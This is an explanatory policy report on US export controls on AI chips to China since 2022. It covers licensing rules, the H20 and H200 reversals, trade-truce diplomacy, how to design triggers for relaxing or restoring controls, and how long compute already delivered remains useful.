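# Designing AI compute restrictions that can be relaxed or restored as diplomatic relations change

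## AI chip controls and the diplomacy around them since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before shipping the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The aim is to limit China's *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI models. American officials have since tightened these controls, left parts of them unenforced, loosened them and tightened them again. Several of these changes came within weeks of talks with Beijing about tariffs or minerals. In early December 2026 the two governments were observing a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. New American limits on rented computing had been in force for a little over two weeks, and Congress was considering more.

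### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted over and over during training as the model processes text, images or other data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip can do thousands of these operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time, and it has fast memory beside the processor so that it rarely has to wait for data. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally built for video games. The American company Nvidia designs the ones that developers want most. AMD, also American, sells competing chips, and Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative, the Ascend. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips linked together in a data centre.

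More compute lets a laboratory train a bigger model or run more experiments in the same time. The amount of compute also limits how many people can use the model afterwards, because every answer takes processing time. Laboratories short of compute can still build good models. *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek redesigned its R1 model to get near-frontier results from the H800, a weaker chip than American laboratories were using. Jay Dawani, who runs an AI software company, told Becher he thought Chinese firms could "keep the lights on" with domestic chips but needed Nvidia's to stay near the frontier.

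Firms that cannot buy chips can sometimes rent them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If the forecast is roughly right, a control that covers only legal sales into China would miss more than a third of the country's advanced compute.

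### How a US export control works

An *export control* is a rule that requires government permission to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls on AI chips.

Whether an export needs a license depends partly on whether the item is on the control list. For chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000.

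Licence requirements also depend on the destination and the end user. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, wherever the company takes delivery. BIS also keeps a blacklist of named organisations, the Entity List, and some rules depend on the end use, such as building a supercomputer.

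If the sale falls under a control, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials judge the application under a *licence review policy*. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", meaning officials start from refusal, or "case by case", meaning they weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip from presumption of denial to case by case for buyers located in China. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because firms apply more readily when refusal is not the starting point. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese firm could hope for a licence to receive H200s in Shanghai but should expect a refusal for its subsidiary in Singapore.

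US export controls can also apply to goods that never enter the United States, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, and BIS extended that rule to advanced computing in October 2022. A *de minimis* allowance normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. According to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule of November 2026 withdraws this allowance for chips in data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

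That newest rule exists because the older licence requirements apply only when a chip is moved. They don't cover a Chinese company that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre.

### The reasons governments give

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the 2022 controls would slow China's development of advanced military and surveillance systems. In 2023 it said its additions would close loopholes and restrict China's ability to buy or make chips that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* calls "critical for military advantage". BIS said the worldwide rule of January 2025 was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and assure supply to countries that accept security conditions. When it loosened the treatment of the H200 in January 2026, BIS again cited national security, which it said depends on American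 leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given a commercial rationale in 2025, that the United States should stay one step ahead of what China can build so that Chinese firms keep buying American chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls by renting remote access to chips. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) China banned exports of certain minerals to the United States in response to American chip curbs. It also warned Chinese companies against using some Nvidia chips, saying they might contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

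### From the first controls to the Busan truce

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, and it cut China off from chips such as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then sold slower versions to Chinese customers, and in October 2023 BIS widened the controls to cover more of them. In December 2024 Beijing retaliated against further American curbs by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in products ranging from chips to military equipment.

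In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May, the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No replacement came for eighteen months. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

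The H20 is the clearest case of a chip control changing with diplomatic relations. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within earlier American limits. In April 2025, as the tariff fight with Beijing escalated, the administration stopped its export. Three months later it reversed the decision and promised licences. Becher relays reports that Lutnick had tied the reversal to talks in which China agreed to resume shipments of rare earths, a group of metals whose supply it dominates. In August Washington also required a 15% share of the sales revenue, a condition with no obvious security purpose.

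Lifting the US restriction on the H20 did not guarantee sales, because Beijing then turned down much of the access it had won. Officials warned Chinese companies against the chip, Nvidia reportedly told its suppliers to stop making it, and in September China's internet regulator barred the country's technology firms from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

That autumn the trade conflict peaked. BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklists to companies owned by listed firms, and on 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. At the end of the month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls and buy American soybeans. The United States would lower some tariffs, keep others at reduced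 rates until 10 November 2026, and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. The listed American concessions do not include relaxing the performance limits on AI chips.

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and on 15 January 2026 BIS changed its review policy to match.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* that Beijing wanted to extend the truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. The results listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) were commercial: an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and Chinese promises to address shortages of rare earths. The leaders also created a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods",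 which excludes advanced chips. The American list of results did not include chip controls. On 31 May, about two weeks after the summit, BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still needed licences, regardless of the Diffusion Rule's status.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported an agreement to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The two sides extended the trade truce by two months and agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reported no progress on chips, Taiwan or rare earths.

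The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but events in Washington had already overtaken it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the sequence of events. The Democrats swept the midterm elections on 3 November. Within a week, leaks set off a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. (Megaspeed maintains that it complies with all applicable laws.) Huang resigned but returned to the job before the end of the month. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the administration announced the remote-access rule, which requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department made a point of saying that the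 Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

At the meeting, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this in an interview afterwards. He also confirmed that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence and mentioned "a paucity of orders" for it, so the Chinese reluctance of 2025 had lasted.

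China's Commerce Ministry protested that the new rule broke the understandings between the two leaders, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before the ban would have returned. Washington had already extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so the main parts of the truce now lapse together on 10 January 2027. Overseas data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain licences, which gives them until mid-February, more than a month after the truce ends.

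In early December, the pressure in Washington was for tighter controls. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) also reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December. Also on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the committee's chairman agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will presumably discuss the truce again.

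### Suspension, termination and snapback

Governments can loosen a control in several ways, and the method they choose determines how easily they can restore it. The *sender* is the party that imposes a restriction, and the *target* is the party it is aimed at. Here the sender is usually the United States and the target is China, but for gallium controls China is the sender and the United States is the target.

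*Suspension* stops a restriction from applying but keeps its legal basis. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, whose text remains in the regulations but has no effect.

*Termination* ends both the restriction and its legal basis, so bringing the restriction back requires a new decision and very likely a new argument. The Diffusion Rule ended this way in November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of it. For the eighteen months before that, the rule still existed, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce it, and exporters could not be sure which parts still bound them.

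*Snapback* means that a suspended or lifted restriction returns unless someone acts to prevent it. The Chinese minerals ban works this way. Beijing could have retaliated against the new chip rule without announcing anything by letting the ban's suspension expire in November. The Affiliates Rule will return in the same way on 10 January if BIS does nothing.

The H200 decision fits none of these terms because BIS kept the licence requirement. It changed only how officials judge applications, and they can still refuse every one.

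### Following relations without losing the reason

BIS justified the 2022 chip controls by citing weapons and surveillance. Soybean purchases and Boeing orders do not change how useful a chip is for either purpose. Yet H20 sales resumed during bargaining over minerals, and although the remote-access rule addressed a known workaround, its timing was at least partly due to a scandal in Washington.

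Rhodium Group projected how the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms would change under looser and stricter controls. If Trump strikes deals and lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers, the ratio falls from about 7 in 2027 to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if Chinese chip production grows well. If Washington enforces strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio doubles in 2027, from 6 to 12, and by 2030 it reaches 17 with weak Chinese production but only 5 with strong production. A strict policy could therefore end the decade at the same ratio as a loose one, depending on how many chips China produces. These scenarios rest on many assumptions, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely.

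One argument for adjustable controls is that if Washington never loosens them, Beijing gains nothing by changing what it does with the chips it has. But if Washington loosens them in return for soybeans, the deal no longer addresses the military reason for the controls, and tightening them later looks like a breach of the trade deal. China's Commerce Ministry described the November rule in roughly those terms. The design problem is how to adjust controls as relations between the two states change, while ensuring that the controls still serve their military purpose.

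## Which events should relax or restore a control

According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, American officials used to adjust security controls when an adversary changed its behaviour, when technology made an item less risky, or when a new threat appeared. Better relations were not among these reasons. Choosing a *trigger*, the event that relaxes or restores a control, is harder for AI chips because governments have at least five reasons for restricting compute, and an event that resolves one can leave the others unchanged.

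### Matching the trigger to the reason

BIS justified its 2022 controls mainly on military grounds. The military risk falls if China keeps American chips away from its armed forces and lets someone check, for example by disclosing who owns each large data centre and admitting inspectors. It rises again if inspectors find the chips at a military institute, or can't find them at all. It does not depend on how well the two presidents get on. But in a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), 20 signatories argue that under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" the army quickly adapts whatever civilian firms develop. If they are right, promises about end users are worth little and only limits on the chips themselves would help. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the Commerce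 Department has already approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and that the Pentagon has linked some of those buyers to the Chinese military.

Better relations don't change the size of a technological lead, and good conduct changes it little. A sender that wants to protect its lead therefore has to decide how the control should respond to the other country's technical progress before it can write a trigger. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" approach, which held Chinese buyers at a fixed level of chip while American firms moved ahead, with a "sliding scale" that lets in better American chips as Chinese ones improve. A new Huawei chip is a reason to relax the control under the sliding scale, but not under freeze-in-place, where it may be a reason to tighten. Rhodium also points out that if every domestic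 advance gives China access to better American chips, the sliding scale gives Beijing one more reason to fund those advances.

Misuse includes criminals using a model to break into computers, or a state using one for repression. A government can reduce criminal misuse by making laboratories test models before release and screen their customers. Warmer relations might bring earlier warnings, but they don't make a model that anyone can download harder to misuse. When the state itself misuses models, the relevant change is in its own policing, which the current trade truce does not address.

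Loss of control means developers build a system they can't correct or shut down. Relations matter more here, because neither government can see inside the other's laboratories. Besides the AI incident channel agreed in September, Bessent has described plans to exchange methods for evaluating models before release, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Exchanging methods is useful, but the risk falls only if laboratories run the tests and hold back systems that fail them. A sensible condition for relaxing controls would be shared test results and a record of acting on bad ones. Beijing could reasonably ask for the same from American laboratories, which chip controls on China don't restrain.

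If a control is meant to create leverage, the sender should relax it only once the target has delivered its concession. In spring 2025 Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear security relevance. It lifted both restrictions after China promised to resume rare-earth shipments. According to a CSIS analysis cited by IANS, American imports of the affected compounds and metals averaged 19.3 tonnes a month from November 2025 to September 2026, compared with 76.8 before China's April 2025 restrictions. Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but China would still have failed a trigger based on shipment volume more than a year after its June 2025 promise.

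### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023. To comply with American rules, the company gave it much less computing power than its best chips. But it kept the fast memory that suits inference, which is the work of running a finished model. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H20 was about 20% faster at inference than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. By April 2025 Chinese technology companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. The institute argued that many would probably end up in clusters large enough to break an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers.

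On 9 April 2025, the day Trump raised tariffs on China to 125%, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export certain chips to China. It imposed the requirement by letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia (2025) told investors the government had explained that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". On 14 April officials said the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

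In June Bessent told Congress there was no "quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths. After Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised it licences, officials' explanations changed. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports several of them. Bessent now called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", the sites of the spring trade talks. He also said sales could resume because Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip". A week later, the commerce secretary said Trump had decided that China could buy the chip "if things are going well with China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025). Chinese officials denied having asked for it.

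John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July asking what had changed since the ban. This was the right question because the stated risk in April was supercomputers, and nobody claimed that Chinese firms had since dismantled one or agreed to inspections.

Bessent's point about equivalent chips comes closest to a security argument, and American regulations contain a test for it. "Foreign availability" exists when the target can get an item of comparable quality elsewhere, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The case for relaxing the control on these grounds was weak. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had estimated in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Rhodium cites other projections of 700,000 or more, but even that figure is little more than half of what Chinese firms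 had ordered from Nvidia. The Institute for Progress put the inference speed of Huawei's newest chip at roughly 60% of the H100's.

### Can a government trade a security control?

The H20 decision set off an argument about whether such controls should be negotiable at all. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks argued that they should not. They first pointed out that Congress authorised controls on exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and on exports that must be restricted to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". The second ground is broader than they admit, since a president could say that securing minerals for American factories is foreign policy. The 15% revenue share that the US government later demanded is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Just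 Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* notes that the same law rules out fees for processing licences and that the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks also argued that either the chips were dangerous and the administration had sold them anyway, or they weren't and it had misled Congress in April. But the danger may have been real and still smaller than the harm from losing rare earths, which American weapons makers also need. Governments do make such trades, but to make one honestly they have to say so at the time. The administration denied the trade in June and described it in July.

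Critics predicted that one concession would bring demands for more. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said China had spent over 40 years trying to make these controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". This premise has the most evidence. Just Security cites reports that the administration froze new export controls before the next round of talks, and CSIS found in 2026 that actions affecting China had in effect stopped after the Busan truce. When Washington issued a new rule in November 2026, Beijing called it a breach. However, Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the H20, the chip they had supposedly won, which is hard to reconcile with this premise. Perhaps they valued American restraint on *new* controls more than the chip.

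Padilla also warned that allies would stop restricting their own exports if Washington might trade its restrictions away. This is plausible but so far mostly a prediction. The Dutch government has objected to an American bill that would press allies to control chipmaking equipment, but Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the government as acting on behalf of ASML, the Dutch equipment maker.

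People who favour bargaining say that leverage is worthless if it is never used. A contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argued that controls erode American leverage by pushing China towards independence. If so, Washington should trade early, while Beijing still values the chips. But the main purpose of a chip control is to keep chips out of China, which it does every month it is in force, whereas the ethane restriction was useful only for bargaining. Bargaining can also make leverage run out sooner. After the brief restriction on design software, Beijing moved money to Chinese software firms, and its urgency outlasted the restriction.

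They also argue that stable relations are a form of safety. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, wrote after the H20 reversal that American controls had left the United States open to retaliation over minerals. She called for narrower measures and more dialogue, and pointed to Cold War arms control as a precedent. She has a point about accidents and loss of control, since governments that don't talk can't warn each other. But the AI talks went ahead in November 2026, the same week Washington announced its limits on rented computing. Beijing did not need looser chip controls to talk, at least on that occasion, although the H200 licences already on offer may have helped.

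Two kinds of trade survive these objections reasonably well. A government can trade away a restriction that it imposed for leverage, and it can relax a security control in return for conduct that lowers the risk behind it. Just Security recommends that Washington state which controls are not negotiable and offer outdated items, such as some machine tools, as concessions. For this distinction to be useful, the government would have to label each control in writing as leverage or security when it imposes it. The H20 control had no such label, and in December 2025 *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, still found the administration's purpose unclear.

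### Who pulls the trigger

Even with the right condition, the choice of who judges it, and when, decides how easily someone can manipulate the result.

| Trigger | Who decides | How fast | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified act | Inspectors or a technical agency | Months to confirm compliance; days after a failed check | Split clusters to stay under a limit; show inspectors only clean sites |
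| Date | Nobody, unless someone extends it | On the day | Stockpile beforehand, or keep extending |
| Official's certification | A minister or the president | Days | Lobby the official; certify on thin evidence |
| Index of relations | Whoever picks the components and their weights | Each quarter or year | Raise the score with cheap gestures |
| Crisis | Heads of government | Hours or days | Cause a crisis to win relief |

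Of the triggers considered here, only a verified act can track the risk directly. The Iran nuclear deal used one, starting the main sanctions relief once inspectors had confirmed specific nuclear steps. The rule must be drafted exactly, because people can read the same threshold differently. Representative John Moolenaar calculated that about 4,550 H20 chips would make a "supercomputer" under American rules, while the Institute for Progress put the limit near 2,700. The institute also calculated that buyers could keep the whole 1.3-million-chip order legal by spreading it over some 500 data centres, though this would be very inefficient. It suggests attaching the condition to the chip as well, with lighter restrictions for chips that can confirm which country they are in.

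Dates are predictable, which helps businesses but also gives everyone notice. News of American controls on high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips, leaked almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Deadlines also lose force when governments keep moving them. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* includes a warning that Washington's repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. The truce is now being extended in the same way. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported the latest extension a day before parts of the truce would have expired.

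Certification is both attractive and dangerous because an official can do it in an afternoon. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cite a New York Times report that Trump decided to release the H20 by the end of an hour-long meeting with Nvidia's chief executive. A duty to publish the finding, with evidence on what had changed and who would receive the chips, would make such a quick decision harder. Quick certification also doesn't guarantee quick supply. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, 56% reported average licence reviews of more than 180 days.

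Lutnick's phrase "if things are going well" is in effect an index of relations without numbers. Adding numbers would make it more consistent, but it still wouldn't measure the right thing. Shortly after China extended its minerals pause on 24 November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, The Straits Times reports. Any index of relations would have risen that day, with no change in who was using American chips. Diplomats might reasonably use such a score to decide when to open talks, but it shouldn't determine when to relax limits on the supply of chips.

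Leaders facing a crisis can't wait for a quarterly inspection, so they need some power to restore a control at once. In 2025, however, a crisis led Washington to loosen its controls, after China cut off rare earths and factories ran short. If a crisis can justify relaxing a control, the country it targets can get it relaxed by causing a crisis. It would be safer to let leaders tighten controls in an emergency but always require the slower inspection before loosening them.

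### Separate thresholds for relaxing and restoring

Chip controls need a gap between the conditions for relaxing them and the conditions for restoring them. Engineers call such a gap *hysteresis*. A thermostat with a single threshold of 20°C would switch constantly whenever the room was near 20, so thermostats turn the heating on at, say, 19°C and off at 21°C. Switching chip controls is expensive. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when the H20 ban arrived, for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

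Suppose that inspectors check each quarter what share of the chips sold to a country are where they should be. A quarter is good if they find at least 97%. Finding less than 92% is a serious breach. Under a single-threshold rule, the sender relaxes the control after any good quarter and restores it after any other. Under a two-threshold rule, it relaxes after four good quarters in a row and restores only after a serious breach. The control starts in force, and the results over three invented years are these:

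| Quarter | Chips found | Single threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Relaxed | In force |
| 2 | 96% | In force | In force |
| 3 | 98% | Relaxed | In force |
| 4 | 98% | Relaxed | In force |
| 5 | 97% | Relaxed | In force |
| 6 | 98% | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| 7 | 96% | In force | Relaxed |
| 8 | 98% | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| 9 | 91% | In force | In force |
| 10 | 98% | Relaxed | In force |
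| 11 | 98% | Relaxed | In force |
| 12 | 98% | Relaxed | In force |

The control changes seven times under the single threshold, mostly because of differences of a percentage point or two that could come from a clerical error or an unlucky sample. It changes twice under the pair of thresholds. The 96% in quarter 7 falls between the two thresholds, so the control does not change. The 91% in quarter 9 restores the control immediately. The country then needs four more good quarters to have it lifted, and has three by the end of year three.

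Requiring four good quarters in a row also helps distinguish honest countries from cheating ones that pass by luck. Suppose a country keeping its promises has a 90% chance of a good result each quarter, a country diverting chips has a 50% chance, and each quarter is independent. If one good quarter were enough, the honest country would wait 1.1 quarters on average and the diverting country only 2. The average wait for *n* good quarters in a row, when each has probability *p*, is (1 − *p*ⁿ) / ((1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ). For four in a row, the honest country would wait about 5 quarters and the diverting country 30. In practice, a cheating country's results would not be independent, because a country that has found a good hiding place will pass every time.

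A target country can exploit the gap by staying within it. If the country has bought 100,000 H20s and inspectors find 93% every quarter, 7,000 chips are missing and the control never returns. By Moolenaar's count, that is more than enough for a supercomputer. The sender could close this loophole by capping the number of missing chips as well as the percentage, or by treating two poor quarters in a row as a serious breach. Some breaches, such as a single confirmed delivery to a weapons laboratory, should count whatever the percentage.

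## What stays behind after supply is cut

In the worked example above, the sender restored its control as soon as inspectors found only 91% of the chips. That stopped the next delivery but didn't affect the chips already delivered, including the missing 9%. An export licence governs a shipment, so withdrawing it affects only goods that haven't left. The buyer keeps the delivered chips, the models it trained on them, whatever its engineers learned, and any factory tools it bought.

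*Residual compute* is the computing power a target still has after the sender cuts supply. How much it should worry the sender depends on the control's purpose. If the control is meant to protect a technological lead, the leftover chips matter less each year because the leaders keep adding more. But better software gets more out of the same chips, so they become a greater concern over time when the control is meant to prevent a particular capability.

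### Two ways to value the same chips

Suppose the target can get no new chips at all. Let *d* be the fraction of its chips that fail or that their owners retire each year, and let the leading developers' compute grow *g*-fold a year. After one year the target has (1 − *d*) of its old stock and the leaders have *g* times theirs, so the target's position relative to the leaders changes by a factor of

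(1 − *d*) / *g*

With *d* = 0.1 and *g* = 4, the factor is 0.9 / 4, or about 22%. A country that began with half as much compute as the leaders would have about 11% as much after one year and 2.5% after two. The formula omits software on the assumption that both sides use the same improvements.

Software does matter for a fixed level of danger, such as a model good enough to break into the computers that run a power grid. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability *a*-fold each year, each surviving chip does the work of *a* old ones, and the effective power of the stock changes by a factor of

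(1 − *d*) × *a*

If *d* = 0.1 and *a* = 3, the old stock becomes 2.7 times as powerful in a year, even though a tenth of it is lost.

### How long chips last

People often confuse chips that have stopped working with chips that are no longer worth the electricity to run. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%, and reports that sceptics of the AI boom expect chips to last only two or three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced a popular version of the three-year claim to an anonymous Google architect, apparently in a paid interview. He found better evidence in a study of Titan, an American supercomputer used from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years, a loss of under 2% a year. Newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster.

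After a cut-off, physical failure is the better guide to *d*, because losing access to newer chips lengthens the economic life of the old ones. The case for short lives is mostly economic. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where electricity is limited, an owner may do better by replacing a working chip with one that does more per watt. Leading developers do move to newer chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that recent chip designs had a median of 3.9 years between their release and the last top-ten model trained on them. But a country that can't buy the newer chip has no such reason to switch off the old one.

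The cut-off could also make failures harder to repair. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from a large American system to project that bigger installations would need 5–20% spare capacity to keep running through failures. A target without spares has to take them from its working stock. It may also lose the manufacturer's help, which buyers of smuggled chips never had. A reasonable central estimate is that 9% of the stock fails each year, with a low case of 2% and a high case of 33%. The high case assumes that chips last three years and that the stock is of mixed ages.

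### How fast the leaders grow and software improves

The usual unit for comparing chip stocks is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, roughly quadrupling each year. The world's total stock only tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The labs' pace has held up since, with Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reporting in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth for the largest individual training runs at about 5x a year. The illustrative *g* = 4 is therefore a fair central value, with a range of 3 to 5.

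The value of *a* is much less certain. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training, using models released up to 2023. It leaves out the later stages that turned chatbots into reasoning systems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, includes those stages and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author says the guess might change from day to day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and also found a median of about 10x. Individual cases ranged from 2x to 400x, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

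Most studies of software progress measure how fast the frontier moves. A target with a fixed stock of compute is usually trying to reproduce what others have already done, which is easier because it can imitate their methods and train on their models' output. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measured the speed of catching up by finding the model that reached each score on a composite benchmark with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the author averaged the results. A critic objected that two wastefully trained models were driving the result. The author removed them and still got 16-fold or 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. The critic then forecast a 13-fold reduction for one capability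 level over the following year, which the author also thought likely.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, found that most of the measured gains in its experiments came from two changes, above all the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of those changes grows with the amount of compute. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from using older ideas at larger scale, and a stock of compute that has stopped growing would not produce those gains. But Epoch points out that capabilities improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

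| Case | *d* | *g* | *a* | Position relative to leaders after a year | Effective power for a fixed capability after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the sender | 33% | 5 | 2 | 13% of before | 1.3 times |
| Central | 9% | 4 | 10 | 23% of before | 9 times |
| Worst for the sender | 2% | 3 | 50 | 33% of before | 49 times |

Neither trend reverses, even in the extreme cases. Chip lifetimes matter least, though they get most of the attention in public arguments. Even if a third of the chips failed every year, a doubling in software efficiency would more than make up for the loss.

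So restoring a control can protect a lead, but it does little against a capability that the target can already reach with its existing chips. If the capability is still out of reach, restoring the control delays it. Suppose the capability needs five times the compute that the target can gather for one training run. With no new chips and 9% of existing ones failing each year, the target reaches it in about 19 months if *a* is 3, and in about nine months if *a* is 10. The delay helps if the sender uses it to strengthen defences, such as by repairing the software that the new model could attack.

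Because of the same trend, a limit on missing chips that was safe at first needs to shrink every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that as efficiency improves, inspectors have to watch more compute to catch training at a given level of capability. If *a* is 3, the 7,000 chips missing in the earlier example would do the work of about 19,000 a year later.

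### What China already has

Nobody outside China, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how much compute the country has. The most complete public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the compute from every channel through roughly the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
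| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

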